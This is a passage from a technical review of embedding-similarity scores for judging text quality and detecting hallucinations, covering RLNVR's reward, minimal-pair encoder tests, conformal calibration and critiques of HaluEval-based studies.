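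Even if the 66% were real, it would be hard to interpret, because every answer labelled as hallucinated came from Llama 2 and every answer labelled as correct came from Llama 3. The classifier may have learned to recognise which model wrote an answer. Repeating the test with right and wrong answers from a single model, each checked for correctness, would settle this.

### RLNVR and closeness to past successes

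Stored outputs are more useful when their labels come from something that people measured. Krishnan and Evans (2025), in *RLNVR*, use posts from the social network Bluesky, each of which shares a news article. Their score for a new post y is

R(y) = max over past posts y′ of [cos(y, y′) × w(y′)]

where w(y′) is the past post's success on a scale from 0 to 1:

w(y′) = (success(y′) − lowest success) / (highest success − lowest success)

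To measure success, they add nine points per repost, four per reply and one per like, then subtract the average for that user's recent posts with links. Without the subtraction, users with many followers would dominate. Suppose three past posts are about an article on how Canberra became the capital, and each author's average is 50 points:

| Past post | Points | Points above average | w |
|---|---|---|---|
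| A, about the rivalry between Sydney and Melbourne | 150 | 100 | 1 |
| B, about the architect | 90 | 40 | 0.5 |
| C, a bare headline | 30 | −20 | 0 |

Four new posts, with made-up cosines, would then score as follows:

| New post | Cosine with A | Cosine with B | Cosine with C | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good post about the rivalry, with the move in 1927 | 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.88 |
| The same post, with the move in 1972 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.87 |
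| Good post with an original joke | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| Near-copy of the bare headline | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.99 | 0.60 |

The false date lowers the score by 0.01. People can share a false post as eagerly as a true one, and if post A had contained the wrong date, the false version would probably have scored higher than the true one.

Another weakness is that an output isn't penalized for resembling post C, the least successful post. Post C has a weight of 0, so similarity to it doesn't affect the score. The near-copy of the headline gets 0.60 for its similarity to post A and scores higher than the original joke.

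A single viral post can also dominate the weights. If post A had been 5,980 points above its author's average, post B's weight would fall from 0.5 to 0.01, and the score would measure little except similarity to A.

Krishnan and Evans take the maximum so that one close match with a very successful post decides the score. With an average, many mediocre matches could outweigh it. Taking the maximum makes sense if the best post succeeded because of how its author wrote it. But as they point out, a post can also succeed because of its timing, a controversy or the platform's ranking algorithm. In that case, the maximum still raises the score of every post that resembles it.

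### The smoothness assumption

Using a past post's success to score a new one relies on smoothness, the assumption that a small distance implies a small difference in quality. If q is the quality of a text on a scale from 0 to 1, one way to write this is

|q(y) − q(y′)| ≤ L × (1 − cos(y, y′))

where L is a constant that limits how fast quality can change. With L at 2, a new post with a cosine of 0.88 to post A must be within 0.24 of A's quality, which is a useful estimate.

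Suppose, however, that a post is worth nothing if its date is wrong, and that the true and false versions have a cosine of 0.99. Quality then changes by 1 over a distance of 0.01, so L must be at least 100. If L is 100, the quality of the post with a cosine of 0.88 must be within 12 of A's, which rules nothing out because quality only ranges from 0 to 1.

No choice of past posts can repair this. For embeddings of length 1, the scores of two new posts y and z can differ by at most

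|R(y) − R(z)| ≤ √(2 − 2 cos(y, z))

If the embeddings of a true and a false version of a text have a cosine similarity of 0.99, the false version can score at most about 0.14 below the true one. Comparing the embeddings of minimal pairs, texts that differ by one small edit, directly shows how close a given encoder places the two versions.

Smoothness is most reasonable for qualities that change gradually and affect much of the text. A post that is slightly more formal than a successful one will probably appeal to nearly the same readers. Krishnan and Evans make the assumption more reasonable by choosing articles first and then collecting posts about them, which gives them several posts on the same subject. The assumption is least reasonable where a single name, number or "not" determines whether the output is correct, as in a dosage instruction or a line of code.

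Scoring by closeness can also fail at a distance of zero. An exact copy of last month's most popular joke has the same embedding as the original but will probably get fewer reposts, because people have already seen it. The embedding doesn't record whether the joke was new when it was posted.

### Good outputs unlike anything before

Smoothness doesn't constrain the quality of a text that is far from every past one. The post with the original joke has a cosine of 0.45 with post A. With L at 2, its quality can differ from A's by up to 1.1, so it could be anywhere on the scale. The result should be "unknown", but the formula returns 0.45, which looks like a mediocre rating. A new post can't score higher than its cosine with the nearest past post, however good it is.

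A weighted average penalizes new ideas less. Dividing the sum of cos(y, y′) × w(y′) by the sum of the cosines gives 0.56 for the good post about the rivalry, 0.52 for the original joke and 0.41 for the copy of the headline, so the joke now scores higher than the copy. The version with the wrong date still scores 0.56, because averaging doesn't correct for errors that barely change the embedding.

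Alternatively, the developer can withhold the score when a new post's highest cosine similarity to any past post is below some minimum, and publish a few of these unscored posts to see how readers respond. Later jokes of the same kind can then be compared with them.

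## Testing which errors the score cannot see

The closer an encoder places a true text and a false version of it, the less their scores can differ, whichever anchor is used. The distance between their embeddings depends on the encoder and the kind of error, and a developer can measure it with a few hundred short texts.

### Three versions of each output

1. Collect outputs that a person has confirmed are correct.
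2. For each one, write a paraphrase that keeps the meaning.
3. Write another version with a minimal edit that makes it wrong, and note the kind of edit.
4. Embed everything with the encoder, prefix and settings of the real score, and take the cosine of each version with the anchor.
5. For each kind of edit, count how often the paraphrase scores higher than the wrong version.

If the score uses reference answers, the confirmed output can itself serve as the anchor. Here are five cases, with made-up cosines in brackets:

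| Anchor | Paraphrase | Wrong version |
|---|---|---|
| Parliament moved to Canberra in 1927. | In 1927, Canberra became the seat of Parliament. (0.91) | Parliament moved to Canberra in 1972. (0.98) |
| Canberra is the capital of Australia. | The capital of Australia is Canberra. (0.98) | Canberra is not the capital of Australia. (0.93) |
| Melbourne hosted Parliament before Canberra did. | Parliament sat in Melbourne until it moved to Canberra. (0.88) | Canberra hosted Parliament before Melbourne did. (0.97) |
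| Walter Burley Griffin designed Canberra. | Canberra's plan was the work of Walter Burley Griffin. (0.93) | Edwin Lutyens designed Canberra. (0.84) |
| Drivers in Canberra must keep left. | Driving on the left is compulsory in Canberra. (0.89) | Drivers in Canberra may keep left. (0.97) |

The paraphrase scores higher in two of the five cases, or 40%, while guessing would give 50%. Five cases are far too few to draw a conclusion, and even 100 cases of one kind would leave a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way.

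In *Sentence Smith*, Li, Michail and colleagues (2025) ran this test on 29 encoders with about 13,000 sets of three sentences. Their software turned a sentence into a graph of who does what to whom, changed one part of the graph and generated a new sentence from it. They kept the new sentence only if an entailment model was over 90% confident that it contradicted the original. Two people checked 200 of the remaining edits and found that at least 98% had changed the meaning.

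The results depended heavily on the paraphrases. In one dataset, the paraphrases reused most of the original words, and in the other, ChatGPT reworded the sentences more freely. On a scale that combines the share of wins with the AUROC, the multilingual encoder LaBSE scored 0.97 on the first dataset and 0.54 on the second. The best encoder, sentence-t5-large, scored 0.95 and 0.80.

### Separating meaning from wording

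That drop shows a flaw in the test. A minimal edit that introduces an error keeps nearly all the original words, while a good paraphrase replaces many of them. An encoder can therefore fail because the error barely changes the embedding, or because the error does change it but the paraphrase's new wording changes it more.

Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, measures shared wording as the number of different words that appear in both texts divided by the number that appear in either. "Parliament moved to Canberra in 1972" scores 0.71 against its anchor (five of seven words), and the paraphrase in the table scores 0.40 (four of ten). The gap was much wider in Frias's own texts, where natural reversals of meaning scored about 0.72 and full rewrites about 0.06.

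To separate the two effects, he wrote four versions of each anchor. Two kept its meaning and two reversed it, with one of each in similar words and one in different words. When he compared reversals in similar words with paraphrases in different words, the AUROC was 0 in 13 of 18 comparisons, meaning that every reversal in those 13 scored above every faithful paraphrase. When he compared texts with equal overlap, the AUROC ranged from 0.44 to 0.82 depending on the encoder and task. On the hardest contrast, where both versions stay close to the anchor's wording, his two best encoders reached 0.79 to 0.90. These figures are rough because each group had ten pairs, and the 0.90 has a 95% confidence interval from 0.73 to 1.

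A developer can get the same information by adding a near-copy to each set. "Parliament relocated to Canberra in 1927" also shares five of seven words with the anchor, so comparing it with the 1972 version isolates the date. Each set still needs the freer paraphrase, because correct outputs vary in wording in real use. If an encoder passes with near-copies but fails with free paraphrases, having a language model rewrite all outputs in one fixed style before scoring may be enough.

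If the anchor is a question, the developer doesn't need a paraphrase. They can compare the correct answer with a minimally edited version of it, since the two have almost the same wording.

### Negation and antonyms

Li and colleagues tested five kinds of edit. The table shows how often the wrong version scored at least as high as the paraphrase, across all encoders.

| Edit to "The big snake bites the tiger" | Wrong version wins or ties |
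|---|---|
| Antonym: "The small snake bites the tiger" | 31.0% |
| Negation: "The big snake doesn't bite the tiger" | 29.2% |
| Swapped roles: "The tiger bites the big snake" | 20.8% |
| Omitted detail: "The big snake bites" | 10.3% |
| Broader term: "The big animal bites the tiger" | 8.7% |

So encoders do respond to negation, but they still get about three in ten cases wrong. The low figures for omitted details and broader terms may be partly due to the filter. The entailment model kept only clear contradictions, and most edits of these two kinds make a sentence vague rather than false.

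Individual examples can be worse than the averages. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) uses a sentence about grants for Fulbright scholars which says that funding "may be available". Under the encoder SONAR, changing this to "may very well be available" gave a cosine of 0.96, while negating one of the sentences gave 0.98. Frias reports a cosine of 0.96 between an instruction to withhold a study drug from patients with chest tightness and one to administer it.

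Mahajan and colleagues also replaced words with antonyms and inserted negations, and in every model they tested, the embedding changed less than they had expected. They tested older encoders and general text generators such as LLaMA, so the result may not apply to large models with contrastive training.

### Numbers and units

*Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (Deng, Duan and colleagues, 2025) compares the embedding of a question with those of a right and a wrong answer. For "Who owns over 15% of the company?", an investor holds a 20% stake in the right answer and a 5% stake in the wrong one. The test has 1,000 questions, each in 18 number formats. Across 13 encoders, the right answer was closer to the question 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

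Accuracy depended heavily on the number's format, averaging 62% for numbers such as 0.8 but 50% for four-digit integers. Qwen3-Embedding-8B, the strongest encoder overall, scored 71% when the word "percentage" followed the number and 52% for four-digit integers. Numbers with more digits were harder, probably in part because encoders often split them into several tokens.

Encoders also did much better on questions about values above a limit than on questions about values below it. A bias toward larger numbers would produce this gap. An encoder that always placed the larger number closer would get every "above" question right and every "below" question wrong, scoring 50% overall. So some of the success on "above" questions may not reflect any comparison with the limit.

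Frias's results for changed quantities and units are worse. He audited a drift guard, a program that should raise an alarm if a rewritten instruction no longer means the same as the original. It raised no alarm for 56 harmful edits. For quantities and units, a faithful rewrite scored above a harmful edit in only 16% of comparisons on one set of texts and 7% on another. But the harmful edits changed very few words and the faithful rewrites changed more, so the difference in wording explains some of the result. The guard's encoder was also among the weakest in his controlled test.

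### Names, roles and causes

Swapping roles changes only the order of the words, so it is a little surprising that encoders missed swaps less often than negations. But many random swaps produce nonsense, such as leaves eating a horse. Swaps that produce a sensible sentence, such as reversing which of two companies bought the other, could be harder to detect.

Reversing a cause is similar to swapping roles. "Canberra grew because Parliament moved there" and "Parliament moved to Canberra because the city grew" have almost the same words and topic. The 20.8% for swapped roles is the nearest measurement, but only a rough guide, since a reversed cause rearranges whole clauses and usually sounds reasonable.

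None of these tests isolates names. A developer who writes pairs of texts that differ only in a name should replace each name with another of the same type, such as "Sydney" for "Canberra", so that the error is realistic. It also helps to include famous and obscure names in both short and long texts. Changing an architect's name alters a large part of a four-word sentence but very little of a biography.

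### Certainty and tense

Weakening an obligation was the hardest error for the drift guard to detect. When an edit changed "must" to "should", a faithful rewrite scored higher than the edited text in none of the comparisons on the first set of texts and in 12.5% on the other. For negation, the figures were 43% and 44%. The edits from "must" to "should" were tiny, so this comparison has the same problem with wording as the one for quantities. Weakened obligations are still a realistic problem for anyone scoring instructions or medical advice, where they can turn a rule into a suggestion.

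Tense has received less attention in these tests. The graphs that Li and colleagues edit leave out some information about tense, so their software can't easily turn "Parliament has moved" into "Parliament will move". A person can write such pairs quickly. These edits are about as small as changing "must" to "should", so they may well be as hard to detect.

### Symbols in code and mathematics

A program that should stop at n − 1 may fail if it stops at n, and changing a plus to a minus can invalidate a proof. None of the tests above changes single symbols, but the results for numbers suggest that the score may miss such errors. The edited symbol is usually one token among hundreds, and the correct and wrong versions have the same purpose, structure and variable names.

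The closest evidence is about whole answers to programming questions. Marín's 212 questions include 65 on Python and TypeScript, and he reports low detection for technical answers that share a fixed structure. A developer can build a test for code by changing one symbol in a working function and running both versions to confirm that the change broke it.

### Why the deciding detail has little weight

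In contrastive training, subject and vocabulary provide most of the information that identifies a matching pair. The benchmarks do little to correct this. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) argues that the usual definition of sentence similarity mainly covers topic and leaves out negation.

Even individual words with opposite meanings share a subject. "Hot" and "cold", for example, both concern temperature. Korun (2026), in *Detecting LLM Hallucinations via Embedding Cluster Geometry*, grouped the word vectors of 11 language models into clusters. Pairs of opposites in the same cluster had cosines of 0.65 to 0.75, compared with 0.40 to 0.50 for pairs in different clusters.

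An embedding can nevertheless record a detail that the score barely uses. Suppose 80% of an embedding's squared length comes from the subject, 15% from the wording and 5% from the deciding detail. To keep things simple, suppose also that changing any of these parts makes the new part perpendicular to the old one. The cosine of two texts is then the sum of the parts they share:

paraphrase: 0.80 + 0.05 = 0.85

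wrong version: 0.80 + 0.15 = 0.95

The wrong version scores higher whenever wording has more weight than the detail. Real embeddings don't separate wording from detail so neatly, but several measurements are consistent with this account. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) examines text encoders trained alongside image encoders. Adding "not" to a phrase shifted its embedding by 0.31 times the embedding's length, in a similar direction for different phrases. For embeddings of length 1, a shift of that size leaves a cosine of 0.95. Yet the shift alone could rank images without the named object above images with it (AUROC 0.70).

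There is similar evidence for roles. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) reports that a code recording which word fills which role could reconstruct about 94% of the variation in Qwen3-Embedding-8B's embeddings of simple sentences. This held even for nouns in roles they never filled in the training sentences. It is less clear how much of the 94% comes from the roles and how much from the words alone.

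Deng and colleagues tested numbers by embedding a sentence about a shareholding with every value from 1 to 1,000. Sentences with neighbouring values had cosine similarities close to 1, whereas the numbers embedded alone were further apart. Most encoders also answered more accurately when the researchers removed the financial context from the questions and answers.

They also tried to recover the numbers from the embeddings with a linear model, but reported adjusted R² values above 1, which cannot be valid measures of fit. The usual adjustment fails when an embedding has more entries than there are test answers. If they applied it to 300 answers, as their description suggests, the unadjusted R² is roughly 0.6 to 0.9 for the large encoders. The numbers would then be fairly easy to recover, although they have little effect on the cosine.

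### Three patterns of false answers

Minimal edits are artificial, and people who are wrong usually change more than one word. Marín sorted the false answers that his non-expert wrote from memory into three patterns:

- **Kept register.** Asked about a Roth IRA, an American retirement account, the person invents a flat 15% tax on withdrawals. The claim is false, but every term belongs to financial regulation.
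- **Filled template.** Asked what GROUP BY does in the database language SQL, the person describes splitting a query across machines, when it actually combines rows with the same value. The answer has the structure of a correct one, with a command, a mechanism and a typical use.
- **Borrowed mechanism.** Asked how the gene-editing tool CRISPR-Cas9 works, the person describes correcting the folding of proteins. This brings in vocabulary from a neighbouring field, which moves the embedding further from the correct answer.

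Marín expected borrowed mechanisms to be the easiest to detect, and a comparison of subject areas supports this. The correct answer was closer to the question in 56.9% of cases in template-like domains and 87.8% in declarative ones, where people explain how something in the world works. Guessing would give 50%. The difference is very unlikely to be chance, but all the false answers came from one person. Marín also doesn't list which of his nine domains are in each group, so other researchers can't easily check the division.

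These results bear on Marín's working hypothesis that angles can't separate a false answer from a correct one with the same vocabulary, names and structure. He acknowledges that it is unproven, but in his conclusion he makes the stronger claim that an angle-based detector "cannot, in principle" catch these errors.

The stronger claim is hard to defend. Deng and colleagues' answers differ only in their numbers, yet Qwen3-Embedding-8B chose correctly 71% of the time in its best format. Training pairs also contain some information about facts. A question about Australia's capital is often paired with a passage on Canberra, which pulls the question's embedding towards Canberra rather than Sydney. An obscure fact may have no such pair, so the hypothesis is much more likely to hold for it.

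### Training encoders on near misses

One remedy is to train an encoder on the errors it misses. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) describes HedgeMPNet, a version of the encoder MPNet with extra training on sets of three texts written by a language model. The texts cover negation and hedging, such as saying that global warming might be real instead of that it is. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* proposes an adapter to make existing encoders more sensitive to negation.

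Earlier results show that such training can work. The classifier in the BERTScore study got much better at judging sentence pairs with swapped words after training on such pairs, but it read both sentences together, which an encoder that embeds each sentence separately can't do. SimCSE improved slightly when trained with contradictory sentences as hard negatives, which suggests that an encoder can become more sensitive to contradiction without getting worse at ordinary similarity.

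Training may harm retrieval more. In the simplified model, it might raise the detail's share from 5% to 20% and lower the subject's to 65%. A paraphrase would still score 0.85, and the wrong version would fall to 0.80. But someone who searches for "Why did Parliament move to Canberra in 1972?" needs the passage that gives the correct year, and that passage would also score lower. A developer can avoid this conflict by using one encoder for search and another for scoring, but would then have to embed every text twice.

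Improvements can also disappear on new texts. Frias replaced the drift guard's encoder with mxbai, one of the two best in his controlled test. On texts from a separate writing session, the guard scored 0.433, below the 0.5 expected from guessing. He also corrected the cosine for shared wording, and this version scored 0.750 on the original texts but 0.533 on the new ones. Frias therefore recommends testing any repair on texts written by someone who didn't help build it.

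### Larger and instruction-following encoders

Larger encoders handle numbers somewhat better. In Deng and colleagues' test, encoders built from large language models averaged 56%, compared with 51% for smaller BERT-type encoders. Across all 18 formats, Qwen3-Embedding-8B averaged 58.5%, while MiniLM-L6, which is about 350 times smaller, averaged 50.6%. Extra training on financial texts didn't help. The finance encoder Fin-E5 averaged 54.0%, slightly below the 54.8% of the general encoder it was built from.

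An encoder's size does not fully determine its performance, though. In Li and colleagues' test, sentence-t5-large had an overall score of 0.87, while gtr-t5-large, a search encoder built on the same family of language models, had 0.69. The test's ranking correlated only moderately with MTEB's (0.54). The encoder cde-small-v1 led MTEB's small models in October 2024 but finished around 20th of 29 on this test.

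A good result with one anchor also may not carry over to another. In Marín's study, which used sentence-t5-large as its main encoder, misconceptions from TruthfulQA still scored closer to their questions than the true answers did.

Some encoders accept an instruction about what kind of similarity matters, such as "compare the dates in these texts". This could give the deciding detail more weight, but the correct and wrong versions receive the same instruction, so it helps only if the encoder has learned to shift its emphasis in response. Instructor-base, an encoder of this type, came ninth in Li and colleagues' test with 0.76. Several of the larger encoders in the numeracy test also take instructions, and their accuracies were still near 50% for long numbers. Trying a few instructions only requires embedding the test texts again.

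### What the theory of single-vector retrieval proves

Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, prove a limit that can seem to explain all these failures. Take n documents with embeddings of d numbers, scaled to length 1. Suppose that for every possible set of k documents, some query must score all k above the rest by at least 2γ. Then

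d ≥ ln(number of possible sets) / ln(1 + 1/γ)

In the proof, two queries that call for different sets of documents must be at least 2γ apart, and only a limited number of points that far apart fit on a sphere in d dimensions. With a million documents, sets of 1,000 and a minimum distance of 0.2, an embedding needs at least 3,296 dimensions. The largest encoders in common research use have about 4,096, and web-scale search often uses fewer than 1,000.

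The minimal-pair test, however, requires the encoder to order only two texts. There are two possible sets of one document, so the formula gives d ≥ 0.29, which even a one-dimensional embedding satisfies. The theorem therefore doesn't prevent an encoder from placing "Canberra" closer to the question than "Sydney". Weller and colleagues also point out that one can't use the theorem to predict which kinds of combinations will fail. The theorem is more relevant when one encoder must separate right from wrong answers to every question about a large collection.

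Their experiments suggest that short vectors aren't the only problem. They wrote 46 short descriptions of what people like, along with 1,000 questions such as "who likes apples?", each with two correct descriptions. Vectors of just 12 numbers can represent all the correct pairs if a program adjusts them directly. Yet even the best real encoders, whose vectors have thousands of numbers, put fewer than 60% of the correct descriptions in the top two places. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model that read all the questions and descriptions together, answered every question correctly.

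In *Retrieval Needs Multivectors*, Agarwal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) construct collections that require exponentially large vectors if each text has only one, but much smaller vectors if each text has several. On a benchmark based on these collections, extra training improved single-vector encoders only slightly and multi-vector encoders substantially. More vectors give an encoder more room to represent details, but BERTScore's blind spots show that training still determines which details affect the similarity score.

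## Setting a threshold and checking that it separates right from wrong

Minimal pairs show which errors barely change the embedding, but not how often a particular model makes them. If a model seldom gets a date wrong but often goes off topic, a score that can't detect wrong dates may still be useful. To find out, the developer has to test the score on that model's own outputs.

### From labelled outputs to a cut-off

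1. Sample outputs at random from the model, using the kind of prompts it will face in practice.
2. Have people mark each output correct or wrong without seeing its score.
3. Split the outputs at random into a calibration set and a test set, keeping all answers to the same question together.
4. Plot the scores of the correct and the wrong outputs in the calibration set, and compute the AUROC.
5. Decide what share of wrong outputs the detector may miss, and set the cut-off to match.
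6. Measure the miss rate and the false alarm rate on the test set.
7. Repeat the test on new outputs whenever the model, the encoder or the task changes.

It is best to choose the target miss rate before seeing the false alarm rate, because afterwards it is tempting to relax the target until the result looks acceptable.

The plot matters because very different detectors can have the same AUROC. Suppose half of the wrong outputs are off-topic and score below every correct output, while the other half are on-topic errors that have the same distribution of scores as correct outputs. The AUROC is then 0.75, but to catch 95% of the wrong outputs, the detector must catch 90% of the on-topic errors, so it also flags 90% of the correct outputs. On the plot, the wrong outputs would form two humps, one overlapping the correct outputs.

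Wrong outputs can be rare. If 5% of outputs are wrong, people have to label about 2,000 to find 100 errors. Choosing prompts that are likely to cause errors saves work but changes the mix of errors. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2023) did this for the human-labelled part of their benchmark, *HaluEval*. They had ChatGPT answer each query three times and kept the 5,000 queries whose answers were least alike. Annotators found hallucinations in 19.5% of the replies. This selection probably removed many of the errors that ChatGPT repeats every time, so a score based on agreement between samples would look better on this set than in practice.

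### Where the labels come from

The labels that mark answers right or wrong must not depend on embedding similarity. In one of its evaluations, *Lowest Span Confidence* (2026) counts an answer as correct if its cosine similarity to a reference answer is at least 0.9. If a developer used those labels to test a proximity score built on the same encoder and references, the score's AUROC would be 1 by construction, even if it accepted every answer with a wrong date.

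Labels based on word overlap can also mislead. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) tested a detector that flags answers to which the model assigned low probability. For one model's answers to search queries, the detector's AUROC was 0.852 when the labels came from ROUGE, which measures word overlap with a reference answer, and 0.584 when they came from GPT-4o-mini. Three annotators checked 200 answers, including many on which the two kinds of label conflicted. Their judgments agreed much more closely with GPT-4o-mini's labels (0.72 on the study's agreement measure) than with ROUGE's (0.14). A language model can therefore do much of the labelling, but people should check a random sample of its labels.

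### Conformal calibration, step by step

A cut-off that misses 5% of the wrong outputs in the calibration set may miss more of the new ones. Conformal calibration is a way of choosing the cut-off that accounts for this:

1. Choose a tolerable miss rate α, such as 5%.
2. Take the n wrong outputs in the calibration set and sort their scores from highest to lowest.
3. Compute k = (n + 1) × α and round down.
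4. Use the k-th highest score as the cut-off, and flag every new output that scores at or below it.

With 99 wrong outputs and α at 5%, k is 5, so the cut-off is the fifth-highest score. If a new wrong output comes from the same source as the 99, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. The detector misses it only if it ranks in the top five, so the chance of a miss is at most 5%. This holds for any encoder and any distribution of scores.

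With fewer than 19 wrong outputs, k rounds down to 0, and the only way to guarantee a miss rate of at most 5% is to flag everything. Even with more, the 5% is an average over all the calibration sets the developer might have drawn. With 99 wrong outputs, the true miss rate of a particular cut-off will usually be between 2% and 10%. With 599, the range narrows to about 3% to 7%.

*Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing* (2025) calibrates on correct outputs instead, which limits the false alarm rate but not the miss rate. Either version needs new outputs to resemble the calibration data. If they don't, the false alarm rate can exceed its target. *GridAnchor* (2026) describes a detector of false claims by AI agents in energy systems, with a target false alarm rate of 5%. The actual rate was 5.07% in normal operation, but 16.74% for true claims made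 at the same moment as a false one.

### Why flagging everything meets the guarantee

A limit on the miss rate only restricts how many wrong outputs a detector fails to flag. A detector that flags every output has a miss rate of zero, so it meets any such limit but is useless.

Suppose the cut-off from the 99 wrong outputs is 0.86, and 260 of 400 correct outputs score at or below it, a false alarm rate of 65%. If the scores were unrelated to correctness, the cut-off would flag correct and wrong outputs equally often, and the false alarm rate would be about 95%. The false alarm rate should therefore be compared with the detection rate, the share of wrong outputs that the detector catches, because a detector does no better than chance when the two are equal.

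Turning scores into probabilities has a similar limitation. A detector that gives every output a 20% chance of being wrong is perfectly calibrated if 20% of outputs are wrong, but it doesn't separate right outputs from wrong ones. In *HalluScan* (2026), the method with the best-calibrated probabilities had an AUROC of only 0.527. Correcting a cosine's scale with a baseline or percentile rank doesn't create separation either.

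### Sinha's test on four datasets

*The Semantic Illusion* (Sinha, 2025) uses conformal calibration to test whether scores can identify answers that the retrieved documents don't support. The main score averages three measures of the answer's distance from the documents. The first is 1 minus the highest cosine similarity between the answer and any retrieved document. The second applies an entailment model to each sentence of the answer, and the third is the share of the answer's words with no similar word in the documents. The target was to detect 95% of the wrong answers.

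| Dataset | Source of the wrong answers | Detected | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Swapped between questions | 95.8% | 0% |
| HaluEval | Written by ChatGPT on request | 94.5% | 100% |
| RAGTruth | Errors by several language models | 94.5% | 88% |
| WikiBio | Errors by GPT-3 | 96.5% | 50% |

All four detection rates are close to the target, as the method is designed to ensure, but the false alarm rates range from 0% to 100%.

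The swapped answers are artificial negatives, wrong answers that a researcher makes for the test. Sinha took them from other questions on the same broad topic, but they were still far from the document. Their distance scores averaged 0.49, compared with 0.11 for correct answers, and the two groups didn't overlap. Contrastive training already teaches encoders to separate a text from passages that belong to other questions, so this test mostly repeats the encoder's training task. A developer who makes wrong answers by shuffling correct ones will probably get an excellent result too, but it will show only that the score can detect answers to the wrong question.

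The RAGTruth result is the most relevant to practice because the models made those errors without being told to. Random guessing with the same detection rate would falsely flag 94.5% of faithful answers, so the observed false alarm rate of 88% is at best slightly better than guessing. The test included only 65 faithful answers, and the 95% confidence interval for the false alarm rate runs from 77.2% to 94.5%.

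The 50% figure for WikiBio is even less certain. About 92% of the 238 biographies contain hallucinations, which leaves around 19 without any. Even if Sinha tested all 19, the margin of error would be about 20 percentage points either way.

These rates are for the combined score, but cosine similarity alone did no better on HaluEval. It detected 94.5% of the wrong answers but flagged every correct one as wrong. The false alarm rate was also 100% with OpenAI's larger text-embedding-3-large as the encoder.

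### How little the HaluEval scores separate

The averages suggest how weak the combined score is on HaluEval. Wrong answers had a mean distance score of 0.332 with a standard deviation of 0.14, and correct answers 0.302 with a standard deviation of 0.12. If both sets of scores were normally distributed, then

AUROC = Φ( (0.332 − 0.302) / √(0.14² + 0.12²) ) = Φ(0.16) ≈ 0.56

where Φ gives the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below a value. Guessing would give 0.50.

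The normal approximation is rough. At 95% detection it predicts 95% false alarms, but the reported rate was 100%. At 80.6% detection, a looser setting that Sinha also tried, it predicts 78%, but the reported rate was 90.2%. Both reported rates are worse than guessing, so the tails of the real distributions must differ from those of the normal approximation. About one wrong answer in twenty was closer to its document than every correct answer in the test. A detector that has to catch nearly all the wrong answers must set its cut-off among those few, so it also flags every correct answer.

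A cruder calculation needs no assumption about the shape of the distributions. The AUROC equals the average detection rate over all false alarm rates from 0% to 100%. Because the score detected only 80.6% of wrong answers at a false alarm rate of 90.2%, it can't have detected more at any lower false alarm rate. Together with the other reported rates, this means the AUROC is at most about 0.82.

Some of the paper's other statements don't fit its numbers. Hallucinated text scores higher than faithful text on both HaluEval and WikiBio, as it should with a distance score, but the paper describes WikiBio as reversed for this reason. The gap is just wider on WikiBio, where hallucinated biographies score 0.162 and faithful ones 0.066. The paper also gives the overlap between the two HaluEval distributions as 28%, although normal distributions with the reported means and spreads would overlap by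 almost 90%.

Sinha generalizes from the contrast between these datasets, claiming that newer models, trained on human feedback, make errors that embeddings can't detect, while older ones like GPT-3 made more obvious errors. That may be true, but the datasets also differ in task, length and labelling, and ChatGPT was prompted to write the HaluEval errors.

### The language-model judge

Sinha also gave GPT-4o-mini 200 HaluEval examples, each with its document, and asked whether the answer was faithful or a hallucination. The model flagged only 7% of the correct answers (95% confidence interval 3.4% to 13.7%), but it caught only 67% of the wrong ones. Comparing its 7% with the 100% for embeddings isn't fair, because a detector can always reduce false alarms by missing more errors.

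For a fairer comparison, Sinha moved the combined score's cut-off to a target of 67% detection and estimated its false alarm rate at about 78%, which is worse than the 67% expected from guessing. The judge's advantage is still about 71 percentage points.

The judge was GPT-4o-mini, but the paper often calls it GPT-4, which is a different and larger model, and an appendix gives the false alarm rate as 11%. The paper also overstates its case in concluding that only reasoning works. A combination of entailment models detected 93.2% of the wrong answers with 57% false alarms, which is too many for most uses but much better than guessing.

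A language model used as a judge needs the same validation as a proximity score. In *FlashAttention with Statistics*, Volodichev, Savichev and colleagues (2026) tested nine small language models as judges on RAGTruth's question-answering data. The best had an AUROC of 0.909 and the worst had 0.501.

### A contradictory result on the same benchmark

Marín reports that cosine similarity separates HaluEval's correct and wrong answers very well, with an AUROC of 0.941. Sinha reports a false alarm rate of 100%, which seems to rule this out. The studies use different metrics, samples and anchors, but this explains only part of the conflict.

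Marín reports an AUROC, while Sinha reports a false alarm rate at one strict cut-off. But if the scores were normally distributed with equal spreads, an AUROC of 0.941 would mean about 29% false alarms at 95% detection. The choice of metric therefore can't explain the difference between 29% and 100%.

Marín used 10,000 examples and Sinha used 629. Sinha's figures are therefore less precise, but the gap is too large to be due to chance.

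Marín compares each answer with its question, while Sinha compares each answer with its source document. This choice could matter a great deal, because an answer may be close to one and far from the other.

One example from Li and colleagues is a question about the political party of the man who opened a theatre in 1972. The correct answer is "Conservative" and the wrong one is "Labour Party", the kind of on-topic error a detector needs to catch. But most of the pairs are less well matched. The correct answers come from an existing question-answering dataset and are often a bare name. ChatGPT wrote the wrong answers, with instructions to make them plausible but false and at most about five words longer than the correct ones. It often exceeded that limit, and the wrong answers are about nine words longer on average.

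Friel and Sanyal (2023), in *ChainPoll*, rejected HaluEval for their tests partly for this reason. Its wrong answers averaged 66 characters and its correct ones 14. About 90% of the correct answers were under 25 characters, compared with 5% of the wrong ones. They warned that a metric could easily learn to separate the two, but its success wouldn't carry over to natural errors.

Volodichev and colleagues later found that word count alone separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.970 on 10,000 HaluEval answers, higher than Marín's cosine. *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* (2026) reports that choosing the shorter answer is right for 95.9% of the pairs. A classifier given only which words were in each answer reached 0.966.

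Answer length could explain Sinha's result. An answer that is only a name can't be very similar to a whole passage, while a wrong answer in a full sentence can repeat much of the passage's wording. The few wrong answers most similar to their documents would then set a cut-off too high for any short answer to reach, so the detector would flag every correct short answer.

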